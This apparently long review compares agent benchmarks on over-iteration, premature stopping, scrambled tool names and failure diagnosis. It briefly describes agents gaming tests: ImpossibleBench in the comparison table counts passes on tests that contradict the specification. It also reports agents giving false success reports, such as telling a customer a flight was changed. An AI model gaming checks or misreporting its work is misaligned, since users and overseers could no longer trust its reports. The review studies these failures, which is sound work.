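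Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest instead, in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, that judgment itself is at fault. They showed models search results that clearly called for a new query. Almost all the models did about 15% to 30% better when the results were presented as outside information than when they were presented as the outcome of the model's own search. But the experiment scores only the next action, so it can't distinguish a model that misjudges the results from one that judges them correctly and carries on anyway. Zhang, Wan and colleagues asked their side question within the model's own search history and still got accurate judgments. However, their unrelated paragraphs were easier to recognize as useless than real search results, which could explain part of the disagreement.

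The time-matched contrast was negative for all four ordinary open models, between −0.11 and −0.02. An agent that has found something useful also has a better reason to answer, so this alone does not prove that the models ignored the useless results. When the researchers estimated the two effects separately, each further judgment that a result was useless changed the smaller models' chance of answering by −0.02 to −0.01, so it made them no more likely to stop.

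The contrast also can't detect a stopping point beyond the action limit. A simulated agent that stops searching after seven useless results scores zero. But when Zhang and colleagues raised the limit to 16 actions, Llama-3.1-8B still answered only 16 of 300 questions on a tool that always failed, and Qwen3-8B answered only 13, so if these models had a stopping point, they seldom reached it.

### Reasons to keep searching

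The basic instructions give an agent some reason to continue. They tell it to answer by interacting with a knowledge base, and they mention neither a limit on actions nor that an unanswered question counts as wrong. An agent could reasonably conclude that searching is free and guessing is unwelcome. To test this objection, the researchers changed what they told the agents, with these effects on the time-matched contrast:

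| What changed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission and a stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission and the five-result rule in words | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Permission, budget and a price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
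| A running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not run |
| The harness enforces the rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Permission made Qwen3-8B answer too soon. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any genuine result.

The stated budget came with a countdown and a warning that unanswered questions count as wrong. The results support much of the objection, because the three smaller models now answered most questions on a failing tool. Over all six patterns, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B did about as well as under the enforced rule, and Qwen2.5-7B did better, at 32.8% compared with 23.7%. But on a failing tool, 51% to 79% of the three models' answers came at the last action. When the budget was raised from eight actions to 16, the median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The models made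 about twice as many calls on a failing tool, but success hardly changed.

Waiting for the deadline is sensible when calls carry no penalty, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a scoring rule that gave one point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 points for each call. The smaller models still waited for the deadline, while Qwen3-32B partly followed the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested on 200 questions, answered nearly every question where the tool was failing, typically at its seventh action. Its overall success rate was 66.3%, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule, although a formatting fix that the enforced-rule runs lacked may explain some of the difference. Its contrast between failure patterns stayed near zero, so an agent can score well here without basing its decision to stop on the evidence.

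Stating the five-result rule in words had a partial effect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Showing the smaller models a running count of the results they had judged useless did not make them stop based on that count either, so losing count is probably not the main problem.

Continuing to search might also make sense if the only alternative is to guess. The researchers therefore offered a second search tool, which always worked but was described as slower and costlier. When the first tool failed throughout, the two Qwen3 models typically switched after one useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action, and its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the first tool worked.

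The scoring also favours guessing, because a wrong answer is penalised no more than a missing one. Haiku's forced answers were wrong on 170 of the 284 questions. Many users would rather be told that the search tool seems broken, but this benchmark would mark that reply wrong.

### Letting the harness end the search

Under the enforced rule, the harness puts the side question to the agent after every result. After five "useless" replies in a row, it removes the search and lookup actions, so the agent has to answer. The rule itself produces the positive contrast in the table, so the change in success is more informative. With a tool that always failed, Haiku's success rose from 0% to 38.0%, Qwen3-32B's from 2.7% to 26.7% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 4.3% to 10.0%. Across all six patterns, the four open models and Haiku gained between 2.6 and 9.7 percentage points. Doubling the budget did not change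 when the open models typically answered.

Some of this gain comes from making agents answer at all. In a control condition, the harness followed the same rule but labeled results useless at random, at each model's usual rate. This control produced about three quarters of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B, just over half for Llama-3.1-8B and a fifth for Qwen3-8B. The failures were so obvious that a crude program, which called a result useless if it shared few words with the question, did about as well as the models' own judgments.

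Five was a suitable threshold because a tool that had failed four times in a row never recovered in any of the six patterns, but the agents could not know this. When Zhang and colleagues made the tool recover after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. Searching on after five useless results is therefore not in itself a mistake. Better evidence of a fault is that most of the agents became no more likely to stop as useless results accumulated, even when calls had a price.

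### New questions and stronger models

The researchers had defined the time-matched contrast after seeing earlier results, so they fixed it in advance as the main measure for a second test on 300 new questions. All nineteen predictions held. The contrast was again negative for the unaided open models and between +0.30 and +0.35 under the enforced rule. The pattern also appeared when three models checked factual claims instead of answering questions.

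The pattern was somewhat weaker with harder failures, where the results were on the right topic but lacked the needed facts. The open models called 84% to 97% of these results useless, and after five such judgments they gave an answer on 2% to 23% of questions.

Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before each action made it less likely to keep searching with a failing tool, but more likely to answer too early. When the tool kept failing, it answered 97% of questions, up from 11%. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of questions before seeing any genuine result.

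Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. Without added instructions, it answered 69 of 100 questions when the tool always failed. Zhang and colleagues had not saved enough of its judgments to compute the usual contrast, so they compared a tool that failed from the start with one that failed from the third result on, at the same step. Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start. This is a substantial response to the evidence, since the open models scored between 8 and 19 points on the same measure under the enforced rule.

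Even so, the enforced rule stopped Sonnet 5 on 65 questions with this tool, and on 29 of those the model had used up its whole budget when it ran without the rule. The rule raised its success rate on the failing tool from 40% to 51%. Sonnet 5 was the strongest model in the experiment, so it is unclear whether newer models still have this problem.

### Stopping too soon

Agents pressed to stop earlier may finish before the evidence supports an answer. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested this with 24 generated tasks, such as looking up a value, adding several or comparing two dates. Each task starts either with everything the agent needs or with a fault in the evidence that the agent can repair, such as a figure for the wrong date. Liu compared four methods of deciding whether an agent may finish, running each task three times from each starting state with each method, for 576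 runs in all.

One of these ways requires a certificate. For each part of the answer, the agent must cite the tool results it used and name the operation that combines them. A program checks that the cited calls succeeded and cover the right items and dates, then repeats the operation to see whether it gives the same value. If any check fails, the agent may not declare the task complete. Leaving out two tasks that served a separate test, three of the methods performed as follows:

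| What decides | Stopped without support, of 66 incomplete starts | Continued needlessly, of 66 complete starts | Supported answers, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| A language model that reads the full trace | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| The certificate check | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The language model often made both errors, so a benchmark needs to count them separately.

The certificate's perfect record is largely due to the study's design. The checking program receives a list of everything a complete answer must contain, and Liu chose most of the faults to violate the conditions the program checks. In real work, someone would have to write that list. Even with better decisions about when to stop, 35 of the 132 runs with certificates ended without a supported answer.

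The controller's 40 errors may be weak evidence of how readily language models stop. In an earlier test, its core component decided every case by fixed rules, without using a model, and wrongly approved 252 of 288 faulty answers.

Agents do end many failed runs themselves on more realistic tasks. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents must get research software running, GPT-5.4-Mini ended 45 runs itself, and 42 of them had failed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended 25 itself, and 5 of them had failed. These counts do not show how many runs ended too soon, because some might have failed however long the agent continued.

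### Calls that add nothing

Agents also make surplus calls when their tools work. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, looked for them in 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web search and other tools. Another Qwen model judged which calls the agent could have dropped, or merged with a neighbouring call, without losing the evidence for its answer. It found such calls in 183 runs (82.8%), and they made up 68.0% of all calls. The researchers group the waste into three forms:

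| Form | Share of the 183 runs | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| A call brings no new relevant information | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| A call repeats an earlier one and gets the same result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| The agent ignores a useful clue and searches elsewhere | 41.5% | 73.7% |

A run can appear in more than one row. Calls without new information include rechecking a settled fact and splitting one request into several. Ignoring a clue is partly a failure to make the right call. In one run, a link to a table of yearly figures for each country appeared in six sets of search results, but the agent never opened it. Only 5 of its 20 calls advanced the task, and it reached the limit without answering.

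Repeated queries and ignored clues are associated with wrong answers but may not cause them, since a hard question can lead to all three. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) also links repeated queries to failure, though they were rare in the six agents it covers. How often agents repeat queries therefore seems to vary a good deal, or to depend on how researchers define a repeat.

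The 68.0% overstates over-iteration because the judge sees the whole run and so judges each search with hindsight. By its standard, every call to a search tool that always fails would be removable, including the first, which any sensible agent would make. Ye and colleagues checked the judge against a program that detects near-identical calls, and the judge labelled 96.9% of those calls as repeats. But repeats are the easiest form of over-iteration to recognize, so this result is weak evidence for the accuracy of its other labels.

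Measuring how long coding agents keep working after their code is correct also relies on hindsight. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) tested every intermediate version of an agent's code. In successful runs by two open models, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the first correct version. The agents could not see the tests, and they spent about half or more of the remaining steps checking their work. Much of that checking may have been prudent. Continuing was more clearly harmful in the 1% to 8% of runs where the agent wrote a correct version, broke it with later edits and submitted the broken one.

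Ye and colleagues also trained models with a reward that penalizes each call more heavily the fewer calls the task should need. In one setting, the nine-billion-parameter model's average fell from 8.26 calls to 3.42, while its success rate stayed at about 40%. The judge classified 58% of the eliminated calls as repeats, but 21% as necessary. A competing method, OTC-PO, bases its target on the model's own shortest correct attempt. When the 27-billion-parameter model was trained with this method, its average fell to 0.01 calls per attempt during training, so it had learned to use its tools almost never.

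## Trying every tool again after their names change

Repeating a tool call is often wasteful, but it can be the only way to find out whether the tool has changed. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this. It gives every tool a meaningless name, lets agents learn by trial what each one does, and then moves some of the names to different tools.

### Five tasks with unlabelled tools

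The agent works in a simulated computer system with 28 tools for actions such as listing a folder or looking up an internet address. A program generates the tasks from 20 templates and computes the answers. Each task needs four tools. In one template, the agent must find an encrypted file, read it, decode it and decrypt the result.

An episode is one session of five tasks, with up to 100 actions per task, so what an agent learns about the tools in the first task can save it time later. Toh and colleagues scramble the names of the tools and their parameters, the labels on the results, and the words for success and failure. The agent sees only a list of names such as "fn_3d8a", whereas FuncBenchGen also gives its functions random names but includes descriptions that show which outputs fit which inputs. If the agent calls a tool with the wrong arguments, the error message lists the ones the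 tool expects. The labels on a tool's results stay the same throughout the episode, so the agent can recognize a tool it has used before even if the name has changed.

In the control condition, everything keeps its plain name. In the others, Toh and colleagues scramble the names and add up to three difficulties:

- **Reassigned names:** Before each new task, seven of the tools exchange names.
- **Timeouts:** A valid call fails 15% of the time. These failures do not use up actions.
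- **Time windows:** In some tasks, one call starts a countdown of ten actions. If the agent does not submit its answer in time, the system resets and generates new values.

### Following the names round

The names always move in a cycle, which gives an agent with a good memory a quick way to find a missing tool. Here is an invented example in which four tools exchange names:

| Name | Before | After |
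|---|---|---|
| fn_a | Reads a file | Lists scheduled jobs |
| fn_b | Contacts a server | Reads a file |
| fn_c | Decodes text | Contacts a server |
| fn_d | Lists scheduled jobs | Decodes text |

The agent needs to read a file, so it calls fn_a and gets a list of scheduled jobs. It remembers that fn_d used to list the jobs. Each tool has only one name, so fn_d must now do something else, and the agent tries it next. fn_d now decodes text, which fn_c used to do, so the agent calls fn_c. That call contacts a server, which fn_b used to do, so the agent calls fn_b, which reads the file. The agent has made three more calls than it needed before the change, and its record of which tool each name refers to is correct again for all four names.

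If these four tools belong to a set of 28, trying the other names at random after the first failure would take 14 calls on average and 27 at worst. Following the cycle always takes three, which is 11 fewer than the random average. If the four were the only tools, random search would be quicker, at two calls on average. Following the cycle means trying every other name that has moved before reaching the needed tool, so it saves calls only by skipping the names that have not moved.

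In the benchmark, seven names move, so following the cycle takes six extra calls. The chance that at least one of a task's four tools is among the seven is about 71%, and one trip round the cycle finds every such tool. The agent therefore makes an average of 0.71 × 6, or about 4.25, extra calls per task.

### Completion rates

Toh and colleagues ran 15 models on 20 episodes per condition. The share of episodes in which the agent completed all five tasks, in percent, was:

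| Model | Plain names | Scrambled | Scrambled and reassigned | Scrambled with timeouts | Scrambled with windows | All difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 85 | 65 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95 | 55 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
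| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean of all 15 | 93 | 32 | 23 | 26 | 19 | 3 |

Sonnet 5 completed every episode with scrambled tool names, even when the names were reassigned. It completed none of the episodes that combined all the difficulties, but solved an average of 2.85 of the five tasks in them.

Scrambling alone caused most of the decline. Eight of the 15 models completed at most one scrambled episode, so the added difficulties could hardly lower their scores further. Among the other seven, reassignment cut the completion rate from 67% to 49%, a drop twice as large as that in the overall mean.

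Some of these failures happened because the model stopped early. In every scrambled episode that GPT-5.4 failed, it used the command that ends the episode, while Sonnet 5 nearly always ran out of actions. GPT-5.4's low scores therefore don't show how much it could have learned about the tools if it had continued.

The difficulties probably also make each other worse. A random search for a missing tool takes more calls on average than a time window allows, so an inefficient search that works when only the names have changed may fail when there is also a time window.

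### Remembering the map without using it

Toh and colleagues looked more closely at how Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 5 recovered from reassignment. A task takes five calls if the agent knows where everything is. With reassigned names, Gemini used an average of 23.7 extra calls on the second to fifth tasks, and Sonnet used 31.9. An agent that follows the cycle should need only 4.25 extra calls, so Gemini used 5.6 times as many as necessary and Sonnet 7.5 times.

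The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because they were still discovering tools. By the end of the first task, they had gotten a proper response from only 21 or 22 of the 28 on average. Even when the names didn't change, they used 4.8 and 11.4 extra actions per task. Subtracting these leaves about 19 and 21 actions added by reassignment, between four and five times the reference figure.

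An agent also can't follow a cycle all the way round unless it knows every tool in it. If it knows 21 or 22 tools, including the one it needs, the chance that it knows all six others in the cycle is only about 13% to 18%, so agents could rarely complete the cycle at the first reassignment.

A better test is whether agents followed single links, since each link requires remembering only one name. Each time an agent discovered that a name had moved, Toh and colleagues checked whether it called the next name in the chain within three actions. Gemini did so 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for random choice. Sonnet did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% for random choice. Sonnet's difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far too small to suggest that Sonnet was following the cycle.

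Both models clearly remembered something. When the names stayed the same, Sonnet's actions per task fell from 25.9 on the second task to 7.0 on the fifth, which suggests it was reusing what it had learned. When the names were reassigned, its actions per task rose from 33.4 to 43.2, so it had not learned a quicker way to search after four rounds of reassignment.

Agents also fail to use available information in other settings. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents facts that later changed, such as a customer's address. Searches of the agents' memory returned the current value 55 times, and the agents acted on it in 30 of those cases. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, report that agents came across a ready-made solution in 79% to 81% of runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but used it in only 37% to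 50% of cases. This result is harder to interpret, because an agent that doesn't use the solution may be declining to take a shortcut.

### More reasoning

Higher reasoning effort raised the models' completion rates. With reassigned names, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of episodes at low effort and 90% at high effort, and Sonnet 5 went from 60% to 100%. At low effort, Gemini failed because it quit, and Sonnet failed because it ran out of actions.

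Extra reasoning did not lead Sonnet to follow the cycle, since it took the next link 14.0% of the time at low effort and 14.1% at high effort. Toh and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning only amplifies an inefficient brute-force search, but their figures show the search becoming less wasteful. From low to high effort, Sonnet's calls to names it had already tried fell from 164 per episode to 132. The tokens it generated per solved task also fell, from 13,274 to 11,652, and Gemini's hardly changed.

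### An external memory

Four of the models also ran with an external memory made up of two tables. One lists what each tool does, and the other lists steps that solved earlier tasks. The agent can update the tables with every action, and the harness puts them in the prompt at every step.

The memory raised the completion rate with reassigned names by an average of 14 percentage points. With all difficulties present, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed ten episodes (50%) with the memory, up from four (20%), and Gemini 3.5 Flash's completion rate rose from 25% to 30%. The other two models still completed none. The memory helped mainly by saving agents from rediscovering what they had already learned. With reassigned names, it reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact repeats of earlier calls from 38.2 per episode to 24.6.

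Yet Gemini followed the next link only 12.8% of the time, compared with 10.9% for random choice. This is the strongest evidence that agents can have the map without using it, because the table was in the prompt whenever the agent chose a call. But the agent wrote the table itself, so some entries may have been missing or wrong.

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected that the names had moved again and decided to clear its map of the tools. This was probably a mistake, although Toh and colleagues present it as careful memory management. Each reassignment leaves 21 of the 28 names unchanged, and an agent needs the outdated entries to follow the cycle.

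External memory works better when the tools stay the same. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) also hid the names and descriptions of tools but never reassigned them. A second model wrote descriptions of the tools based on the agent's calls. With these descriptions, GPT-5 solved 80% of the tasks in the hardest version, compared with 44% for an earlier method that tested each tool separately.

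When tools do change, an agent's memory can preserve outdated instructions. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) showed this with ordinary names. In one task, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants under "attendees". The calendar service then renames that field "guests". It still accepts calls that use "attendees" but ignores the participants listed there. When scheduling a second meeting, the agent often uses "attendees" again and reports success.

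Xu and colleagues compared agents with out-of-date experience to agents with still-valid experience. Out-of-date experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when the agent kept the experience as notes or a reusable script. Announcing the update barely helped. Telling agents to read back what the service had stored raised success from 46% to 91%, but these agents made more than twice as many model calls per task as agents with valid experience.

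### Over-iteration or poor inference

For most of the searching in ScrambleToolBench, agents had good reason to keep making calls, so it wasn't over-iteration. The needed tool always exists under some name, and Sonnet 5 always found it when only the names changed. By contrast, agents that keep querying a search tool they have judged useless gain nothing by persisting. The main fault in ScrambleToolBench is poor inference, which led agents to choose their calls badly.

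Some runs also show over-iteration. Qwen 3.6 27B did not notice that a file-search tool's name had moved, and kept calling the old name. It guessed that the results were empty because the file's name might end in a number, and tried new search patterns. But counting repeated calls would overstate the problem, because repeating an old call is also the natural way to check whether a name has moved.

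Agents may infer poorly because they never think of following the cycle, or because they cannot do so reliably. Telling them the method would help to separate these explanations, but Toh and colleagues did not report such a test. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, ran a similar test with interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which worked at a time. The working group changed without notice, and agents scored well if they called mainly that group after each change. Ye then told them to reuse whatever had last succeeded and to switch after a failure. This raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86, but MiMo-V2.5's only from 0.13 to 0.15. GPT-5.5, the stronger model, could follow the strategy but had not adopted it unprompted. Following a cycle of names is more complicated, so this result may not apply to it.

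### Are meaningless names a fair test?

Real tools rarely have names like "fn_3d8a" and no description. Toh and colleagues reply that they chose this worst case to isolate reasoning about how tools behave. They add that real tools' names and descriptions can be misleading, incomplete or out of date, so agents should not depend on them too much.

This is a reasonable defence of the test as a measure of inference, but the scores don't show how much trouble odd names would cause in practice. In *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025), replacing tool names with generic labels lowered an agent's success rate only slightly, from 74.0% to 73.5%, while masking keywords in the descriptions lowered it to 63.4%. *Live API-Bench* (2025) found that meaningless names lowered scores by about 3% where the tools had detailed descriptions, but to nearly zero where the tools were generic and their descriptions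 harder to interpret. ScrambleToolBench removes names and descriptions together, so the fall from 93% to 32% can't be attributed to the names alone.

The reassignment is even less realistic. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 real tool servers through their published versions and found that developers had modified or removed 54.6% of the original tools. The most common changes were new descriptions, added tools and altered parameters. A developer who renames a tool would normally retire the old name rather than give it to another tool, so there would be no cycle to follow.

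Ordinary renaming can be almost harmless to an agent that has not used the old names. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) reports that renaming parameters but leaving the new names visible lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, while adding one irrelevant tool lowered it by 4.7 points. Xu and colleagues found much larger losses in agents that had already used the old version successfully, even when the new field name was visible.

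ScrambleToolBench has no condition in which tools have plain names and some of those names move to different tools. In such a condition, an agent would have to trust what a tool did over what its name suggested, which is closer to the misleading documentation that Toh and colleagues cite in their defence.

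## How the designs compare and what their scores measure

The eight main benchmarks and experiments differ in what they change and in how they decide that a failure has occurred.

| Case | What varies | What stays fixed | Control condition | How a failure is identified | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFailBench | Whether the question needs a tool | Tools and instructions in each field | Common-knowledge questions | A program and two model judges vote on the trace | The model had good reason to doubt the result |
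| ImpossibleBench | Whether the tests contradict the specification | The coding task | The original tests | Any pass on the altered tests | The model took the test for the real requirement |
| MANTRA | The request and the passages behind it | The manual and tools in each domain | None | Rules applied to the trace | The agent misunderstood the manual, or the rule is wrong |
| FuncBenchGen | Functions, depth, distractors, restated values | The graph, when values are restated | The same graph without restated values | The first of four tests that a call fails | The agent never worked out which function feeds which |
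| Sinha and colleagues' running totals | Turns and planted errors | Length of the history, when errors are planted | A history without errors | Lower accuracy at the same turn | Looking up and adding at once is hard, not remembering |
| Oolong | Input length and printed labels | Texts and questions, when labels are printed | The same input without labels | A wrong or missing answer | The model ran out of room or declined to answer |
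| Zhang and colleagues' failing search tool | When the tool fails and recovers | Question, paragraphs and action limit | A tool that always works | Stopping rates at the same step | An agent that has found something has more reason to answer |
| ScrambleToolBench | Scrambled and reassigned names, timeouts, time windows | Tools and task templates | Plain names | An unfinished episode | The agent was still discovering the tools, or gave up |

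FuncBenchGen, the running totals and Oolong each take their headline score from one experiment and their best diagnostic evidence from another. Oolong's headline score, for example, falls as the input grows, but only the comparison with printed labels helps to explain why. ToolFailBench's controls differ from its traps in content as well as in whether they need a tool. The controls therefore measure a separate failure, needless calls, and do not explain why models skip tools on the traps.

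### Rules and judges

Applying a rule to the trace takes little compute and produces the same result every time. *TIDE* (2026), which is unrelated to TIDE-Bench, uses such a rule to find agents that are stuck. If an agent returns to an earlier state and then immediately repeats the same actions, the repeated actions count as a loop. An agent that opens a drawer, closes it, then opens and closes it again in a run of ten actions has a loop ratio of 20%. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, the ratio was 32.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

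A rule can establish what an agent did, but rarely why it did it. Agents with more loops tended to do worse, but a hard puzzle could cause both the loops and the failure. The rule for detecting loops also counts repeated actions that change nothing, so an agent that sensibly checks a slow tool twice would appear to be stuck.

A model judge can recognize a correct answer in unexpected words, but it also makes errors. Soni used kappa to measure agreement among ToolFailBench's three raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.78 for skipped tools and 0.53 for ignored results. Rare labels tend to lower kappa, but even raw agreement on ignored results was only 86%. Most models ignored fewer than 6% of results, so small differences between them on this measure mean little.

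Judges' accuracy also depends on what the tester tells them to look for. In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked eight models what, if anything, had gone wrong in each of 400 short traces. When the models chose from a list of nine labels, such as "wrong tool selection" and "looping", they were right on 69% to 95% of traces. Accuracy fell by 14 to 40 percentage points, to between 54% and 62% for every model, when they instead described the problem in their own words and a program matched each description to a label. Much of the apparent difference in the models' diagnostic skill therefore depended on having the list.

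Part of the drop may come from how descriptions were matched to labels. A model might write that the agent "used an old address", which could fit either a wrong argument or outdated memory. Where the program found no match, another model chose the label. Mazaheri and Mazaheri estimate that 3% to 5% of descriptions got the wrong label, but they did not measure this. No person checked the original labels, which came from the same model that wrote the traces, so a high score with the menu may partly reflect agreement with that model's habits.

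The experiment tests models that read traces rather than agents at work, but instructions can help an agent in a similar way. Telling an agent that tests may be faulty, or that a tool's output is ground truth, supplies part of the judgment the benchmark is meant to measure. Labels also vary between research teams, so a list of nine is one of many possible choices. Albayaydh and colleagues found over sixty named error categories in the 27 papers they surveyed and merged them into six groups, but acknowledged that another team might have grouped them differently.

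### Contrasts and interventions

Comparing matched conditions can support a causal claim if the tester assigns runs to conditions. Zhong and colleagues do this by giving agents the same coding task with original and altered tests. Zhang and colleagues' time-matched comparison only partly meets this requirement, because the agent's own actions and judgments determine whether a run counts as having an earlier useful result. Comparing a tool that fails from the start with one that fails from the third result avoids this problem, because the harness controls when the tool fails.

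Zhang and colleagues also checked whether their side question had distorted the judgments. The open models often stated a judgment in their ordinary reasoning, and it matched their answer to the side question at 87% to 96% of decision points. The time-matched contrast remained negative when calculated from these stated judgments, so the result does not depend on how the researchers obtained the judgments.

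Comparing two conditions takes many runs. If an agent succeeds about half the time, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about 390 independent runs in each condition. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570. Using the same generated tasks in both conditions usually reduces these numbers.

Adding a difficulty to a task shows that it can make an agent fail. To measure how many existing failures depend on a suspected cause, researchers can remove that cause instead. For example, restating known values halved GPT-5's failures on small FuncBenchGen tasks.

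The weakness of interventions is that one change can have several effects. *TIDE* measures the value of memory by comparing an agent's performance with and without the record of its earlier steps. Several models did better in FrozenLake without the record, and the paper suggests that irrelevant details had hindered their reasoning. But removing the record also makes the prompt much shorter, which could explain the improvement on its own.

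The best remedy is a placebo, a change that resembles the intervention but lacks the part that should matter. Mehrotra and colleagues' irrelevant values were placebos, as were the random judgments in one of Zhang and colleagues' control conditions. An intervention with a placebo gives the strongest causal evidence of the four methods, but the tester must start with a specific suspected cause and run every task at least three times.

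A rule that sorts errors by type can help identify the likely cause of a failure. In FuncBenchGen, for example, comparing the four types of error with and without the restated values would show whether restating them mainly prevents premature calls or the use of outdated values.

### The same failure with different evidence

Two agents can make the same false claim for different reasons. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in fault-injection tests, where the tester deliberately makes a tool return something false. In one test, an agent tries to change a flight, and the tool reports success but leaves the booking unchanged. The agent could discover this by reading the booking again.

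In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report, usually by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. Most of these agents were not ignoring evidence when they first used the false information, because only 17 had already seen the unchanged booking. Another 27 saw it afterwards, and 57 never saw it.

Models with the same overall rate can therefore have different faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both relied on the false report in every run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged booking in its 30 runs. Terra saw it in 22 of 25 runs, but in 20 of those it had already used the false report. GPT-5.6 Luna always saw the booking first and relied on the false report only once in 29 runs. A reminder to check might help DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Terra mainly needs to check earlier.

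These comparisons are observational, so they do not prove that earlier checking would have prevented the errors. An experiment by He and colleagues came closer to a causal test by removing a cue that prompted agents to read the booking back. The number of runs in which the agent saw the booking in time fell from 54 to 0 out of 115, and the number in which it relied on the false report rose from 76 to 115.

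They also warn against using a single measure of recovery. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged booking too late, 26 stopped endorsing the false report by the end. Of the 17 that had seen it in time and relied on the report anyway, only 3 did. Withdrawing a claim doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken. He and colleagues therefore recommend reporting prevention, later correction and actual repair separately, and stating how many runs support each claim. For this fault, there are only 17 examples of agents relying on false information despite having the contrary evidence.

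### When a limit changes the label

A limit on calls or text can make one failure look like another. Soni capped every reply in ToolFailBench at 1,024 tokens. If a model uses them all on reasoning before it writes a call, the trace contains no call, and the program labels the run a skipped tool. This may have affected QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that got stuck repeating itself in 34 of its 1,000 runs. In Oolong, hitting the text limit looked like bad counting, and in ScrambleToolBench an inefficient search could end in a missed time window.

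The direction of the bias depends on the label. A call limit hides over-iteration if it ends the run early, but it can also create skipped steps, because an agent that uses up its calls on retries never reaches the later steps. Recording how each run ended would reveal many of these cases, and repeating the failed runs with a higher limit would test them more directly.

### Finding the first error

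In MANTRA and FuncBenchGen, one mistake can produce several recorded errors, so a diagnosis should start from the first error. A tester who introduces the fault knows where the errors began. *ToolRobustBench* disturbs one stage at a time: the tool's description, the user's request, the tool's output or the running environment. Over 15,456 tests of seven models, disturbing the tool's output did the most harm. This shows which kind of disturbance agents handle worst, but not which mistakes they make most often without a disturbance.

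Automated judges find it harder to locate the first error in an ordinary trace than to notice that something went wrong. In He and colleagues' tests, two of the better judges scored 0.82 out of 1 for detecting that an agent had relied on a false value, on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. They found the exact step where this first happened in only 49% and 51% of cases. People found the task much easier, and three reviewers all chose the same step in 84 of 86 cases.

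Some judges also mistook a fault in the tool for a failure by the agent. One judged 20 runs in which the agent had not relied on the false value and marked 16 as failures. Such a judge would penalize an agent for encountering a fault even if the agent handled it correctly.

Part of the difficulty may come from inconsistent step numbering. In *AgentAtlas*, the models identified the exact critical step in only 9% to 15% of traces, but came within one step in 77% to 94%. Mazaheri and Mazaheri suspect that either the labels or the models marked the tool call while the other marked its result. A benchmark that reports first errors has to specify which step to mark, the call or the result.

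### One change, several abilities

Even a well-matched contrast may involve more than one ability. *PrimBench*, whose software is called WebStress, is designed to prevent this in tests of web agents. It has 519 tasks on seven simulated websites and 530 altered versions. Each alteration targets one of seven abilities, such as planning, patience or verification (checking that an action worked). Together, a task and its alteration may involve at most two of these abilities. The designers argue that if everything else stays the same, a lower score on the altered version isolates the targeted ability.

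In one of PrimBench's own examples, an agent clicks to star an email, but the server returns an error for the first two attempts. The agent doesn't notice that the star is missing and reports that it has finished. PrimBench counts this as a failure of patience, because a patient agent would have tried again, but it could equally be a failure of verification, since the agent didn't check the result.

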